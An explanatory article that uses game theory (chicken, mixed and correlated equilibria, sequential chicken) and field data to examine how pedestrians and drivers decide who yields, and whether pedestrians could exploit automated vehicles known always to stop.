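# Predictable automated vehicles and the game of chicken between drivers and pedestrians

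## What game do drivers and pedestrians play at a crossing?

The game of chicken is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Each of two players would like to go while the other yields, and both do worst if both go. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve is the "chicken", but a driver and a pedestrian are in the same situation when the pedestrian wants to cross in front of the car. Automated vehicles (AVs), whose software steers, brakes and chooses when to go, have given the model a practical use. If other road users can predict that an AV will stop for them, they may treat it differently from a human-driven vehicle. Whether that makes streets safer or lets people exploit the AV's predictability depends partly on how human drivers and pedestrians play the game with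 each other.

A pedestrian reaches a crossing with no traffic light on a two-lane street as a car approaches at 30 miles an hour, about 40 metres away. Neither the pedestrian nor the driver wants to stop. If either waits a few seconds, both get where they are going, but if neither does, the car hits the pedestrian. Adam Millard-Ball, an environmental studies scholar whose work on AVs and cities is the subject of UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, writes that "pedestrians routinely play the game of chicken." On his account, a pedestrian weighs the time saved by crossing now against the odds of injury or death.

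### The costs and the equilibria

One way to model the encounter is to measure every outcome in seconds of delay. Suppose that when one side goes and the other yields, the one who goes loses no time and the one who yields loses 4 seconds. If both hesitate, each loses 2 seconds, which is about right if each is then equally likely to be the one who waits. If both go, each loses 100 seconds, which represents the delay a player would accept to avoid the collision. A realistic figure would be much higher, even for a broken leg, but 100 keeps the arithmetic simple. In each cell below, the pedestrian's delay comes first and the driver's second.

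| | Driver goes | Driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian goes** | 100, 100 | 0, 4 |
| **Pedestrian yields** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing only their own. Suppose the driver goes and the pedestrian yields. A pedestrian who switched to going would lose 100 seconds instead of 4, and a driver who switched to yielding would lose 2 seconds instead of none, so this pair is an equilibrium. The pair in which the pedestrian goes and the driver yields is an equilibrium for the same reasons. The other two pairs are not equilibria, because if both go, either would do better by yielding, and if both yield, either would do better by going. The game therefore has two equilibria in pure strategies, meaning that each player does one thing for certain.

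In both outcomes the pair loses 4 seconds in total, and the only difference is who loses the time. The pedestrian and driver can agree completely that one of them should go, while each still prefers to be that one. They also can't bargain over it in the time available. Two cars that meet on a narrow road have the same problem. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) blamed the deadlock partly on the lack of any custom of bidding for the right of way.

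There is a third equilibrium, in which each side follows a mixed strategy, choosing between going and yielding at random with fixed probabilities. To find it, let the driver go with probability *q*. A pedestrian who goes loses 100 seconds whenever the driver also goes, so the average loss is 100*q*. A pedestrian who yields loses 4 seconds if the driver goes and 2 if the driver hesitates:

4*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 2*q*

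Going is better for the pedestrian when 100*q* < 2 + 2*q*, that is, when *q* < 1/49, and waiting is better when *q* is above 1/49. At exactly 1/49 the pedestrian is indifferent, and a player is willing to mix the two actions only when indifferent. The table is the same from the driver's side, so in the equilibrium each of them goes with probability 1/49.

Over 2,401 encounters (49 times 49) in the mixed equilibrium, on average both sides hesitate in 2,304, exactly one side goes in 96, and both go and collide in one. Each player loses an average of 100/49 seconds per encounter, or about 2.04. A crossing with a hundred such encounters a day would have a collision roughly every 24 days.

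The mathematics works without anyone choosing at random. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, the game theorist Robert Aumann (1987) offers a more natural reading, in which each player picks a definite action and the probabilities describe the other players' uncertainty about that pick. This fits a street crossing well. The driver knows whether they mean to brake, but the pedestrian does not, and has to allow for the occasional driver who is distracted or drunk, which are the cases Millard-Ball mentions. The 1/49 is then a threshold for the pedestrian, who should walk if they think the chance of the driver going is smaller than that and wait if they think it is larger.

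The greater the loss from a crash, the less doubt it takes to keep a pedestrian on the kerb. If a crash counts as a loss of *C* seconds instead of 100, the threshold becomes 2/(*C* − 2). This is 1 in 499 for a loss of 1,000 seconds, and 1 in 499,999 for a million seconds, which is still under twelve days. Pedestrians who value their lives realistically should therefore wait if they have even the faintest suspicion that a driver will not stop. A vehicle that everyone knows will stop matters to the game because it removes that suspicion.

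### Settling who goes first

Most encounters never become a gamble because drivers and pedestrians already share a convention, meaning an expectation about who goes first. The convention might be that pedestrians wait for a gap in the traffic, or that anyone with a foot already on the crossing goes first. Either works if both sides follow the same one. It then needs little policing, because where drivers customarily go first, a pedestrian who steps out anyway avoids a 4-second wait but ends up in a collision.

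The driver's reason for keeping to that custom is much weaker. A driver who stops out of courtesy, for a pedestrian who expected to wait, loses 2 seconds. Breaking a convention by going first is dangerous, but breaking it out of politeness is only a nuisance, as when the driver and pedestrian wave at each other and the car behind sounds its horn. A convention cannot divide the delay between drivers and pedestrians. If drivers always go, pedestrians lose 4 seconds every time, and nothing in the table makes that rule better or worse than its opposite.

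A traffic light can split the delay between drivers and pedestrians. Suppose each gets the green in half of all encounters. If both obey, there are no collisions, and each loses 4 seconds half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 2 seconds. Both have good reason to obey. Someone facing a red light knows that the other side has a green and will go, so they would lose 100 by going and 4 by waiting. Someone facing a green knows the other side will wait, so they lose nothing by going and would lose 2 by hesitating.

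This arrangement is a simple case of what game theorists call a correlated equilibrium. The idea goes back to Aumann's *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974), although another author named it that same year, according to a fiftieth-anniversary review under the same title by Forges and Ray (2024). In Aumann's 1987 definition, a random device picks an action for every player and suggests to each only their own action. The suggestions form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from theirs while everyone else complies. Any random choice among Nash equilibria qualifies, as long as all the players see the result. A fair traffic light is one example, since it acts as a coin toss between the two pure equilibria of the crossing game.

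The light reduces the average loss only slightly, from 2.04 seconds in the mixed equilibrium to 2. All of the difference comes from preventing the crash that would otherwise occur in one encounter in 2,401. The light would save more time if mutual hesitation caused longer delays. If each side lost 3 seconds when both hesitated, each would go with probability 1/33 in the mixed equilibrium and lose about 3.03 seconds on average, compared with 2 seconds under the light.

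Aumann also showed that a device can sometimes do better than any lottery over Nash equilibria, and the 1987 paper uses chicken as the example. The payoffs there are gains, so higher is better. If both players yield, each gets 6. If only one goes, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both go, neither gets anything. In the mixed equilibrium each player averages 4⅔. The device instead selects one of three outcomes with equal chances: both yield, only the first goes, or only the second goes. Each player sees only their own suggestion. For a player told to yield, there is an even chance that the other was told to go, so obeying brings 4 on average and disobeying brings 3½. Both players obey, and each averages 5.

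At the street crossing, this trick gains nothing because the pair loses 4 seconds in total whether one side waits or both hesitate. A fair light therefore already does as well as any fair device could. Forges and Ray report that a vast majority of subjects follow such suggestions in laboratory experiments with a mediator, though it is hard to separate the possible reasons why.

At a crossing with no light, a player can also try to win outright by commitment, which means making it known, before the other side chooses, that they will not change their action. In *Strategic moves and commitment*, Collins makes the point that a commitment has to be observable and irreversible, using the standard example of a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. If the other driver sees this, only one column of the table is left. The other driver would lose 100 by going and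 4 by yielding, and so yields. If the other driver doesn't see it, the first driver has gained nothing and can no longer swerve.

Schelling illustrated commitment by imagining a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever makes the first such offer in a negotiation wins, because the other party can only take it or leave it. But if the parties bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, leaving them stuck with incompatible positions. In a negotiation over a house, the result is no sale, but on a road it is a crash, so commitment is a riskier way to settle the game than a convention or a traffic light.

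Schelling also noticed that the advantage may go to the party known to be unable to receive messages, since the other side's signals can't deter them. A pedestrian who steps out while looking at their phone is in that position, provided the driver notices. Half in jest, Schelling offered a "formal solution" to the right-of-way problem in traffic, in which the first driver to become fully and visibly insured against everything wins. That driver has no reason to avoid an accident, the other driver knows it, and no company will insure the other driver.

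On ordinary streets, drivers and pedestrians can commit themselves in milder ways than by throwing away the steering wheel. A pedestrian walking briskly towards the kerb needs a moment to stop, and the driver can see that. Earlier studies found that drivers yield more often to pedestrians who approach this way, according to the literature review in *Identifying Built Environment Factors Influencing Driver Yielding Behavior at Unsignalized Intersections* (Li, Klavins and colleagues, 2023). To the pedestrian, a car's speed is a similar commitment, whether or not the driver intends it. In Li and colleagues' own data from Minnesota, each extra mile per hour went with a 21% drop in the odds that the driver would yield, and speed was the strongest predictor. They explain this by saying that fast drivers find it harder to stop.

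### What a real crossing changes

The table treats the two sides alike, but on a street the pedestrian risks injury or death, while the driver, protected by the car, risks a dented bonnet, a court case and a guilty conscience. Even at 20 miles an hour, a speed that traffic on American main roads seldom slows to, about 10% of pedestrians who are struck die, according to the studies used in Streetsblog USA's *Want Drivers to Stop at Crosswalks?* (2023).

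Including this difference in the game has an odd effect on the mixed equilibrium: the pedestrian, who has more to lose, would be about ten times as likely to go as the driver. This is because each side must go with the probability that makes the *other* side indifferent between going and yielding. If the pedestrian's loss from a crash rises to 1,000 seconds and the driver's stays at 100, the driver must go only once in 499 encounters, while the pedestrian goes once in 49, as before.

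That does not match what people see at the kerb. When the stakes are unequal, the pair is more likely to settle into the pure equilibrium in which the driver goes and the pedestrian waits. As in Schelling's joke about insurance, the driver is already partly "insured" by the car. The pedestrian can see this, and a threat to keep going is more believable from the side that would suffer less. The opposite equilibrium is just as stable mathematically, so the evidence for this outcome comes from observing streets.

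Li and colleagues filmed 18 Minnesota intersections without signals in the summer of 2021, in daylight, for one to two weeks each. From the video, a trained coder logged 3,314 encounters in which either the driver yielded or the pedestrian had to. These two outcomes are the game's two pure equilibria. Drivers yielded in 40.38% of the encounters. Pedestrians waited 9.43 seconds on average and 59 at most, so the 4 seconds in the table is a low estimate. The coder also marked 16 close calls, about one in 207 encounters, though this count relies on one person's judgement.

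The 40% figure is much higher than the yielding rate at most of the sites. Two busy sites, both with painted crosswalks, raised it because they accounted for 1,480 of the encounters and drivers there yielded about 68% and 70% of the time. At 13 of the 18 sites the rate was below 18%, and at two of those no drivers yielded. The median rate across sites was about 15%.

Schneider, Sanatizadeh and colleagues (2019) found something very close to this in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, where they watched 20 intersections without signals on two-lane roads during weekday afternoon rush hours in autumn 2016. Drivers yielded 60 times out of 364, or 16%, and the best site reached 60%. Speed limits were only 25 or 30 miles an hour. Streetsblog USA reported similar results from staged crossings, in which trained researchers approached crosswalks with instructions not to enter unless the driver stopped. One driver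 in eight yielded at 30 miles an hour, and one in four yielded where the crosswalk had high-visibility markings.

Pedestrians' behavior also fits the pattern. *Understanding Factors That Influence Driver Yielding to Pedestrians* (Minnesota Transportation Research, 2024), an account of the Minnesota research, reports that only 4% of pedestrians set off before there was a sufficient gap in the traffic. More than 34% kept waiting even after a gap had opened, conceding more than they needed to. Most pedestrians concede the game before it starts instead of betting that the driver will stop.

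Streetsblog SF's *Most Milwaukee Drivers Don't Yield to Pedestrians at Crosswalks* (2018) points out that drivers had a legal duty to stop for people crossing at the places Schneider and colleagues observed. Five times out of six, they did not stop. The law required one of the game's two equilibria, in which the driver yields, but in practice people usually followed the other, in which the pedestrian yields. Statute alone cannot move people from one to the other. If a pedestrian relies on the law while the driver relies on habit, both go. The sensible pedestrian therefore waits, and each driver who passes learns again that pedestrians wait. Change is possible but tends to be slow. Li and colleagues cite a campaign on a university campus that reduced the share of drivers who failed to yield from 61.42% to 55.19%.

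Customs also differ from place to place. *Defining interactions*, a review by Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020) of research on how road users deal with one another, lists cultural expectations alongside traffic rules and road layout among the things that shape how people interpret an encounter. A visitor who learned to cross in a city where cars stop can be in danger in one where they do not, while someone used to cars not stopping may wait needlessly at the kerb. The American counts suggest that customs also vary within cities. Yielding rates in Milwaukee and in Minnesota differed far more from one crossing to another than between the two places' typical sites. Li and colleagues found more yielding near restaurants and bars, and nearer to parks and schools, where drivers have reason to expect people on foot. Pedestrians and drivers who know the neighbourhood therefore have a good deal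 of information that the payoff table leaves out.

Two drivers at a junction without signals play the same game. Markkula and colleagues' definition of a road interaction covers both cases, since it requires only that at least two road users behave as if influenced by the possibility that they both intend to occupy the same space at the same time in the near future. In the game-theoretic work they review, the payoff usually depends on who passes first, and a collision is a large loss for both. The harm from a crash is more nearly equal between two cars than between a car and a person, so the symmetric payoff table fits better, and neither driver has an obvious reason to yield. Conventions therefore matter more, such as priority for the road user who arrived first or for the one coming from the right.

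A convention between two drivers often fails because one assumes that the other will yield. Markkula and colleagues cite research that identifies this assumption as a key factor in fatal intersection crashes. Each driver in these crashes may have acted sensibly given what they expected, but the two were playing their parts in different equilibria.

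## What changes when everyone knows the vehicle will stop?

Millard-Ball (2016) argues in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* that pedestrians have little reason to wait for a vehicle if everyone knows it will stop. Most pedestrians now let the car go first, as they did in the counts from Milwaukee and Minnesota, because they have more to lose in a collision and don't want to risk meeting a drunk or inattentive driver. An AV is never drunk, and its makers program it to follow the law, so pedestrians who know this can cross whenever they like.

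According to an account from UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball modelled the crossing twice, and the pedestrian yielded to a human driver but claimed the right to cross and won when software was driving. Stepping into the road anywhere, even away from a crosswalk, is enough to make a risk-averse car slow down. Millard-Ball also expects cyclists to ride in the middle of the lane, and suggests that automated vehicles might cut in front of one another, since each could count on the other to brake.

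In the payoff table for the crossing, an AV that always yields leaves only the right-hand column. The pedestrian loses nothing by going and 2 seconds by waiting, so the pedestrian goes and the AV loses 4 seconds. In the mixed equilibrium, each side lost about 2.04 seconds per encounter, and one encounter in 2,401 ended in a crash. Predictability therefore removes the crash risk and puts the whole delay on the AV, but it only reduces the pair's total delay from 4.08 seconds to 4. It saves no time compared with the usual custom, in which the driver goes and the pedestrian loses the 4 seconds. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018), the full journal version of the argument, adds that this disadvantage in city traffic may put people off using AVs.

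### How sure a pedestrian has to be

No real vehicle stops every time, so the pedestrian needs a rule for how much doubt to tolerate. Let *p* be the chance that the vehicle fails to yield to someone who steps out. Compared with waiting, a successful crossing saves *g* seconds and a collision costs *C* seconds. Crossing pays on average when (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *pC*, which is the same as

*p* < *g*/(*g* + *C*)

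This is a little simpler than the threshold for the payoff table, because it treats the wait as equally long whatever the vehicle does.

Suppose that crossing now saves 10 seconds and that a collision is as bad as losing 1,000,000 seconds. Crossing is then worthwhile only if the chance that the vehicle fails to yield is below about 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that a human driver fails to yield once in 1,000 times and an AV once in 1,000,000. The expected loss from stepping out is then 1,000 seconds in front of the human driver and one second in front of the AV. The pedestrian therefore waits for the human driver, because crossing would have to save nearly 17 minutes to justify the risk, but walks in front of the AV.

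These numbers are illustrative. Ten seconds is close to the average wait of 9.43 seconds in the Minnesota videos. A million seconds is on the low side, since Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, would expect people to value a real collision at "millions of seconds". The two failure rates are guesses, chosen to fall on either side of the threshold. They are much lower than the share of drivers who don't yield to a pedestrian waiting at the kerb (five in six in Milwaukee), because the rule concerns only the few drivers who wouldn't brake even for somebody already in front of the car.

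The conclusion depends on how large a loss a crash is assumed to be. If a collision counts as a loss of 10 million seconds, the threshold falls to one in a million, and the AV in the example is no longer safe enough to step in front of. The argument works only if AVs are extremely reliable and pedestrians believe that they are.

Pedestrians probably can't learn by watching that AVs fail to stop less than once in 100,000 times. To be about 95% confident of that, they would have to see 300,000 stops without a single failure, and nobody sees that many. Pedestrians who trust AVs this far must be relying on the vehicles' reputation, or taking more risk than the rule allows. Some may not trust them at all. In the encounters analysed in *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026), pedestrians yielded more often to AVs than to human-driven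 vehicles.

### Why caution is not enough

Millard-Ball attributes the pedestrian's advantage to the AV's aversion to risk. In the mixed equilibrium, however, a more risk-averse vehicle makes the pedestrian *less* likely to go. This is the odd effect of unequal stakes again, because the pedestrian's probability of going depends on the vehicle's loss from a crash. If the AV's makers program it to treat a crash as a loss of a million seconds instead of 100, the pedestrian goes once in 499,999 encounters instead of once in 49. With a loss that large, even a tiny chance of meeting a pedestrian is enough to deter the vehicle from going, so in equilibrium the pedestrian rarely goes.

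This calculation is not a good forecast of what people would do. *Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings Are Not in Line With the Nash Equilibrium* compared four game-theoretic models of such encounters and reached the conclusion stated in its title. But the calculation shows that caution alone doesn't lead to Millard-Ball's conclusion. A cautious player in a game of chicken still prefers to go if the other side is going to wait, and a pedestrian can't rule out that the vehicle predicts the pedestrian will wait.

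The conclusion follows if the AV is committed to yielding and the pedestrian knows it. Players in a game of chicken normally commit to not yielding in order to win, as when a driver throws the steering wheel out of the window. An AV's makers instead commit it to yielding, for the sake of safety and the law, which lets the pedestrian win. UCLA Luskin's *Millard-Ball on Programming Autonomous Vehicles for Safety* summarises a later podcast interview in which Millard-Ball argued that a pedestrian who is confident that the AV will stop has nothing to deter them from taking the right of way.

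Even an AV that was not fully committed to stopping might shift the custom of who yields in the pedestrian's favour, if it were cautious enough. Unequal stakes tend to favour the side with less to lose, and an unprotected pedestrian has more to lose in a collision than the AV does. The AV would therefore have to act as though a collision were worse for it than for the person it hit.

The same assumption largely determines the result of the first of two games in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018). A cyclist reaches a zebra crossing and can yield, get off and walk across, or cycle across. The approaching vehicle, which may be automated (an AV) or human-driven, can go or stop. The cyclist scores 20 for cycling across in front of a vehicle that stops and −500 for being hit while doing so. Michieli and Badia set the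 AV's scores so that stopping is its best action whatever the cyclist does, even if the cyclist is waiting for it to pass. The encounter is therefore no longer a game of chicken, and the cyclist cycles across while the AV stops.

Against a human driver, the cyclist is still playing chicken. In the game's mixed equilibrium, the cyclist goes in 14 encounters out of 221, about 6%, and the driver goes in 7 out of 261, just under 3%. Multiplying the two gives a collision in about one encounter in 589. Encounters with AVs produce no collisions, so automating half the vehicles halves the rate. Michieli and Badia simulated the game a million times at each of several speeds and found that collisions fell as the share of AVs rose. The scores they used made this result almost inevitable, so the simulation is weak evidence that AVs reduce collisions, but it clearly shows what follows if AVs always stop.

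Lower speeds led to more collisions in the simulation because the cyclist had less to fear and crossed more often, but each collision was less likely to be fatal. Michieli and Badia cite World Health Organization figures showing that a person struck at about 30 km/h has a 10% chance of dying, compared with 50% at 45 km/h. A safer vehicle can therefore do less harm even if people take more risks around it.

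### When AVs look like other cars

Michieli and Badia assume that the cyclist can tell an AV from a human-driven vehicle, because AVs will probably look quite different. This assumption is important because pedestrians who can recognise an AV can take advantage of the first one to arrive in town, while those who can't have to judge every car by how cars behave on average.

With the same illustrative failure rates as before, and a penetration rate of *a* (the share of vehicles that are automated), the chance that the next car fails to yield is

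*a*/1,000,000 + (1 − *a*)/1,000

This falls below 1 in 100,000 only when *a* exceeds about 99.1%. The table gives the average loss from stepping out, in seconds, as the share of AVs rises. Crossing is worthwhile only when the loss is below the 10 seconds saved.

| Share of AVs | Chance that the next car fails to yield | Average loss from stepping out |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 seconds |
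| 50% | about 1 in 2,000 | 500 seconds |
| 90% | about 1 in 9,900 | 101 seconds |
| 99% | about 1 in 91,000 | 11 seconds |
| 99.9% | about 1 in 500,000 | 2 seconds |

When 90% of vehicles are automated, the remaining human drivers account for 99% of the risk to pedestrians. As long as pedestrians can't tell the vehicles apart, a few careless human drivers deter them from stepping out in front of any AV, even though it would stop.

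The 99% figure depends on how often human drivers fail to yield. If they failed only once in 10,000 times, an AV share of about 91% would be enough. Even then, people would not start stepping out in front of unrecognisable AVs until these had replaced nearly all other cars, which would take many years. Pedestrians can recognise a taxi with conspicuous sensors on its roof, so they could start stepping out in front of it sooner. But a pedestrian on a two-lane street needs both lanes to be safe, so recognising the AV in the near lane doesn't help if a person is driving the car in the far one.

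### What the brakes allow

An AV programmed always to yield can still hit someone who steps out too close to it. Millard-Ball acknowledges this, saying pedestrians can cross with impunity only where speeds and sight lines leave the vehicle room to brake.

A car moving at speed *v* and slowing at a steady rate *b* stops after a distance of *v*²/2*b*. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car at about 7 metres per second squared, so it stops in about 13 metres from 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres per second) and about 5 metres from 30 km/h. The car also travels some distance before the brakes come on. Michieli and Badia use a driver reaction time of 1.5 seconds as a worst case, which adds 20 metres at 30 miles an hour, for a total of 33. Assuming an AV reacts in half a second, it would stop from the same speed in just under 20 metres.

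In the example at the start, the car was 40 metres away, so either kind of vehicle could have stopped. If the pedestrian steps out between 20 and 33 metres ahead, the AV can stop but the slow-reacting driver can't, and at less than 20 metres neither can. If a person comes out from behind a parked van and the AV first detects them 10 metres ahead, it would still be travelling at about 42 km/h when it hit them. Had the same AV been travelling at 30 km/h, it would have stopped in a little over 9 metres, just short of the pedestrian. Whether people can safely exploit an AV therefore depends on its speed at least as much as on its software.

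These are emergency stops, which throw passengers against their seat belts. A gentler stop needs a much longer distance. At the 2.5 metres per second squared that Michieli and Badia assume in their second game, a car needs 36 metres to stop from 30 miles an hour, even with no reaction time. A pedestrian who steps out 25 metres ahead of an AV is probably safe, but the people inside have to endure harder braking as well as the few seconds' delay counted in the payoff table.

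In Michieli and Badia's second game, a pedestrian standing where there is no crosswalk decides whether to cross one lane, which takes about 2.67 seconds, and the vehicle then keeps going or brakes. The result depends on how far away the vehicle is. If there is enough time to cross without the vehicle braking, the pedestrian crosses. If there is enough time only when the vehicle brakes, the pedestrian crosses and the vehicle brakes. If even braking would not leave enough time, the pedestrian stays on the pavement.

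Michieli and Badia drew the initial distance at random between 10 and 50 metres and ran the game a million times for each kind of vehicle. Pedestrians crossed more often in front of AVs. However, Michieli and Badia set the average speed at 30 km/h for AVs and 50 km/h for human-driven vehicles, because they reasoned that people tend to break speed limits. This difference in speed makes it hard to tell how much of the result comes from automation.

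By a rough calculation at the average speeds, the pedestrian can cross in front of the AV if it is more than about 13 metres away, and in front of the human-driven vehicle if it is more than about 35 metres away. If the human driver also travelled at 30 km/h, the second distance would fall to about 21 metres, which would remove roughly two-thirds of the difference between the vehicles. The remaining third comes from the driver's reaction time.

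In another version, the human driver's reaction time varied and the pedestrian couldn't observe it. The pedestrian expected the driver to react faster than they did in about 3% of cases, and 0.036% of cases ended in an accident. These figures estimate the risk from the inattentive driver Millard-Ball describes, though Michieli and Badia say all their values still need support from real data.

### A vehicle that is known to go

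Predictability can also favour the vehicle. If everyone knows that a vehicle will go, it is in the position of the driver who has visibly thrown away the steering wheel. The pedestrian waits, the vehicle loses nothing, and again nobody gets hit. Trains, for example, are about the most predictable vehicles, and few people try to make one yield.

The weakness that Millard-Ball describes comes from predictable *yielding*. On the table's figures, an AV that always went would be just as safe as one that always yielded, and it would never lose any time. But when pedestrians predict wrongly, someone who doesn't realise that an AV will yield only waits unnecessarily, while someone who doesn't realise that it will go could be run over. Any street may have small children, people who can't see the vehicle and visitors who don't know the custom. Designers therefore have a good reason to prefer yielding,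 even though pedestrians can exploit it.

Michieli and Badia tried a version of the zebra-crossing game in which the law gives the AV priority and fines anyone who crosses in front of it. In the only equilibrium, the cyclist yields and the AV goes. This result depends on the fine and on a second change, which raised the cyclist's scores for waiting to 15 if the AV stops and 18 if it goes. The fine alone would lower the cyclist's score for riding past a stopped AV by 15 points, to 5, but waiting while the AV also stopped scored only 3 in the original game. Riding would still beat waiting when the AV stops, and the game would again be chicken, with an equilibrium in favour of each side. Michieli and Badia also assume that the fine is certain, which overstates what police can enforce.

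### When the vehicle stops making progress

If pedestrians go first every time, an AV on a busy street may hardly move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. According to Trautman's Caltech doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), it occurs when a robot's surroundings become so complex that its planning software classifies every way forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes pointless manoeuvres, although there is usually a path it could have taken.

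Trautman tested several robot planners over 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours. A planner that only reacted to obstacles was not good enough once the crowd exceeded 0.55 people per square metre. A planner that expected people to make room for the robot, as they do for each other, performed about as well as a person steering it by remote control, in crowds of nearly one person per square metre. A planner that ignored this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Trautman concluded that the robot needs a model of how people and robots make way for each other, and that better predictions of individual people would not solve the problem.

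An AV that yields to everyone can freeze for a different reason. Soni and Fox point out that people quickly learn they can push in front of a robot that always stops for obstacles. Such a robot might predict the crowd perfectly and still not move, because it correctly predicts that the next person will walk in front of it. Trautman's remedy depends on people making room, and they have less reason to do that for a vehicle that always yields.

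Freezing also comes in degrees. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) criticises treating it as something that happens only in the densest crowds, and gives the example of an AV creeping across an intersection. It cites one study in which a robot's performance was already three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, while another study found no literal freezing below 0.55.

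A formula from traffic engineering gives an idea of how busy a street has to be before this happens. W. F. Adams derived it in 1936 for a pedestrian waiting to cross a stream of cars, and the National Academies' *Guide to Pedestrian Analysis* (2022) still uses it. It works equally well with the roles reversed, for a car waiting to cross a stream of pedestrians. Suppose that pedestrians step out at random, at an average rate of *r* per second, and that the AV needs a gap of *t* seconds to get through. Its average wait is

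(*e*^(*rt*) − 1)/*r* − *t*

When arrivals are random, the chance that a gap is longer than *t* is *e*^(−*rt*), so the AV waits through an average of *e*^(*rt*) − 1 gaps that are too short before a long enough one comes. Multiplying that number by the average length of a short gap gives the formula.

Suppose the AV needs a 5-second gap. The last column below assumes that every car in the queue needs its own 5-second gap, so the average time per car is the wait plus 5 seconds.

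| Pedestrians per second | Chance that a gap is long enough | Average wait | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% | 1.5 seconds | about 550 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 17 seconds | about 160 |
| 1 | 0.7% | 142 seconds | about 24 |

With ten times as many pedestrians, an AV that always yields waits nearly a hundred times as long. At 0.1 pedestrians a second, or 360 an hour, the delay is trivial, and most streets are quieter than that. The Minnesota cameras recorded an average of fewer than 200 encounters per site over one to two weeks of daylight. That count excludes pedestrians who never met a car, but even with them included, the AV would have had little delay at most of those sites. It would face long delays outside a large railway station during the evening rush hour.

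Cars are delayed more than the average wait suggests because they have to queue one behind another. Weiss (1963), in *An Analysis of Pedestrian Queueing*, notes that pedestrians waiting at a kerb all see the same gap and can cross together, so their queue empties whenever a long enough gap appears. If cars arrive faster than the gaps let them through, their queue can grow without limit. On the table's assumptions, with 0.5 pedestrians a second, this would happen above about 160 cars an hour. The true threshold is somewhat higher because a car following closely behind another doesn't need a full 5 seconds to itself.

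People don't arrive quite at random, either. Cowan (1984), in *Adams' formula revised*, objects that cars travel in bunches with longer gaps between them. Pedestrians also bunch when they walk in groups or have just been released by a traffic light. For the same total flow, larger bunches leave longer gaps, which can help whoever is waiting. In one of Cowan's two comparisons, the average delay fell as the bunches grew. This advantage could disappear when the bunches varied more in size, because anyone who arrives during an exceptionally long bunch must wait for all of it to pass.

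Pedestrians already put up with this kind of delay. The National Academies' guide estimates the gap in traffic a pedestrian needs by dividing the crosswalk's length by a walking speed of 3.5 feet per second and adding 3 seconds. For a street 24 feet wide, that is about 10 seconds. If no drivers yield, a pedestrian there waits about 7 seconds on average when 360 cars pass per hour, and about 54 seconds when 1,080 do. The same arithmetic applies to an AV that always yields, because it has to wait for a gap between pedestrians.

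The waits in the table apply when every pedestrian insists on going first. If some let the AV pass, only those who insist count towards *r*. On a street with one pedestrian a second, the AV waits 142 seconds if all of them insist, 17 seconds if half do, and 1.5 seconds if one in ten does.

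## How does the game run when both sides approach step by step?

The payoff table treats a crossing as a single choice, but a pedestrian and a driver can watch each other for several seconds and change their minds more than once before they meet. Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, turned chicken into a game with many moves, known as Sequential Chicken. It applies to an AV that meets a pedestrian or another vehicle where no sign or signal gives either priority. The aim was for an AV to solve the game as it drove, so that it would know at each moment whether to slow down and might avoid the freezing robot problem.

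The model divides each player's path into squares and time into turns. On every turn, both players simultaneously choose to move one square (slow) or two squares (fast), and a player yields by slowing. Each can see where the other is, but they can't signal, steer round each other or stop. A player who could stop might wait forever, and the mathematics only works if every game ends. The choices have to be simultaneous because if the players moved alternately, the rule about who moves first would break the tie, and real road users have no such rule.

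The squares count down to 0 where the paths cross. In Soni and Fox's version, the players crash if both are on square 0 or 1 at the end of the same turn. The crash region is two squares long because a fast player covers two squares in a turn and could otherwise jump over it. They also state every outcome in seconds, as in the payoff table, so only the crash cost is unknown.

### The last choice

Suppose a turn lasts one second and a crash counts as a loss of 100 seconds. A player who moves slowly for one turn falls one square behind. A square takes half a second at full speed, so yielding once delays the player by 0.5 seconds. That is much less than the 4 seconds in the earlier table, because the player slows down only briefly.

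When both players are two squares away, they crash whatever they do, because a slow move takes a player to square 1 and a fast one to square 0. Their last chance to avoid a crash is at three squares. Losses are in seconds, with the pedestrian's first in each cell.

| | Vehicle fast | Vehicle slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian fast** | 100, 100 | 0, 0.5 |
| **Pedestrian slow** | 0.5, 0 | 100.5, 100.5 |

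If both players go fast, they arrive on square 1 together, and if both slow down, they arrive on square 2 together and can no longer avoid a crash. They are safe only if they choose differently, because the fast player then leaves the crash region just as the slow one enters it.

Let the vehicle slow down with probability *q*. A pedestrian who goes fast loses 100(1 − *q*) on average, and one who slows down loses 0.5 + 100*q*. The two are equal when

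*q* = 99.5/200 = 49.75%

The table is the same from the vehicle's side, so in the mixed equilibrium each player yields slightly less than half the time. They make the same choice, and therefore crash, in half the cases. Each loses 50.25 seconds on average.

When both sides approach step by step, yielding can be as dangerous as going. In the one-shot game, yielding was always safe, and two players who both yielded lost only 2 seconds each. In the step-by-step game, two road users who each keep giving way get closer to a collision without deciding who goes first. Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles*, compare this to two people on foot who keep dodging to the same side.

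### Working backwards

The rest of the solution starts from that last choice and works outwards. Call the average loss at each pair of positions its value, and write *v*(*x*, *y*) for the value when the pedestrian is *x* squares away and the vehicle *y*. Each turn leads to one of four new pairs of positions:

| | Vehicle fast | Vehicle slow |
|---|---|---|
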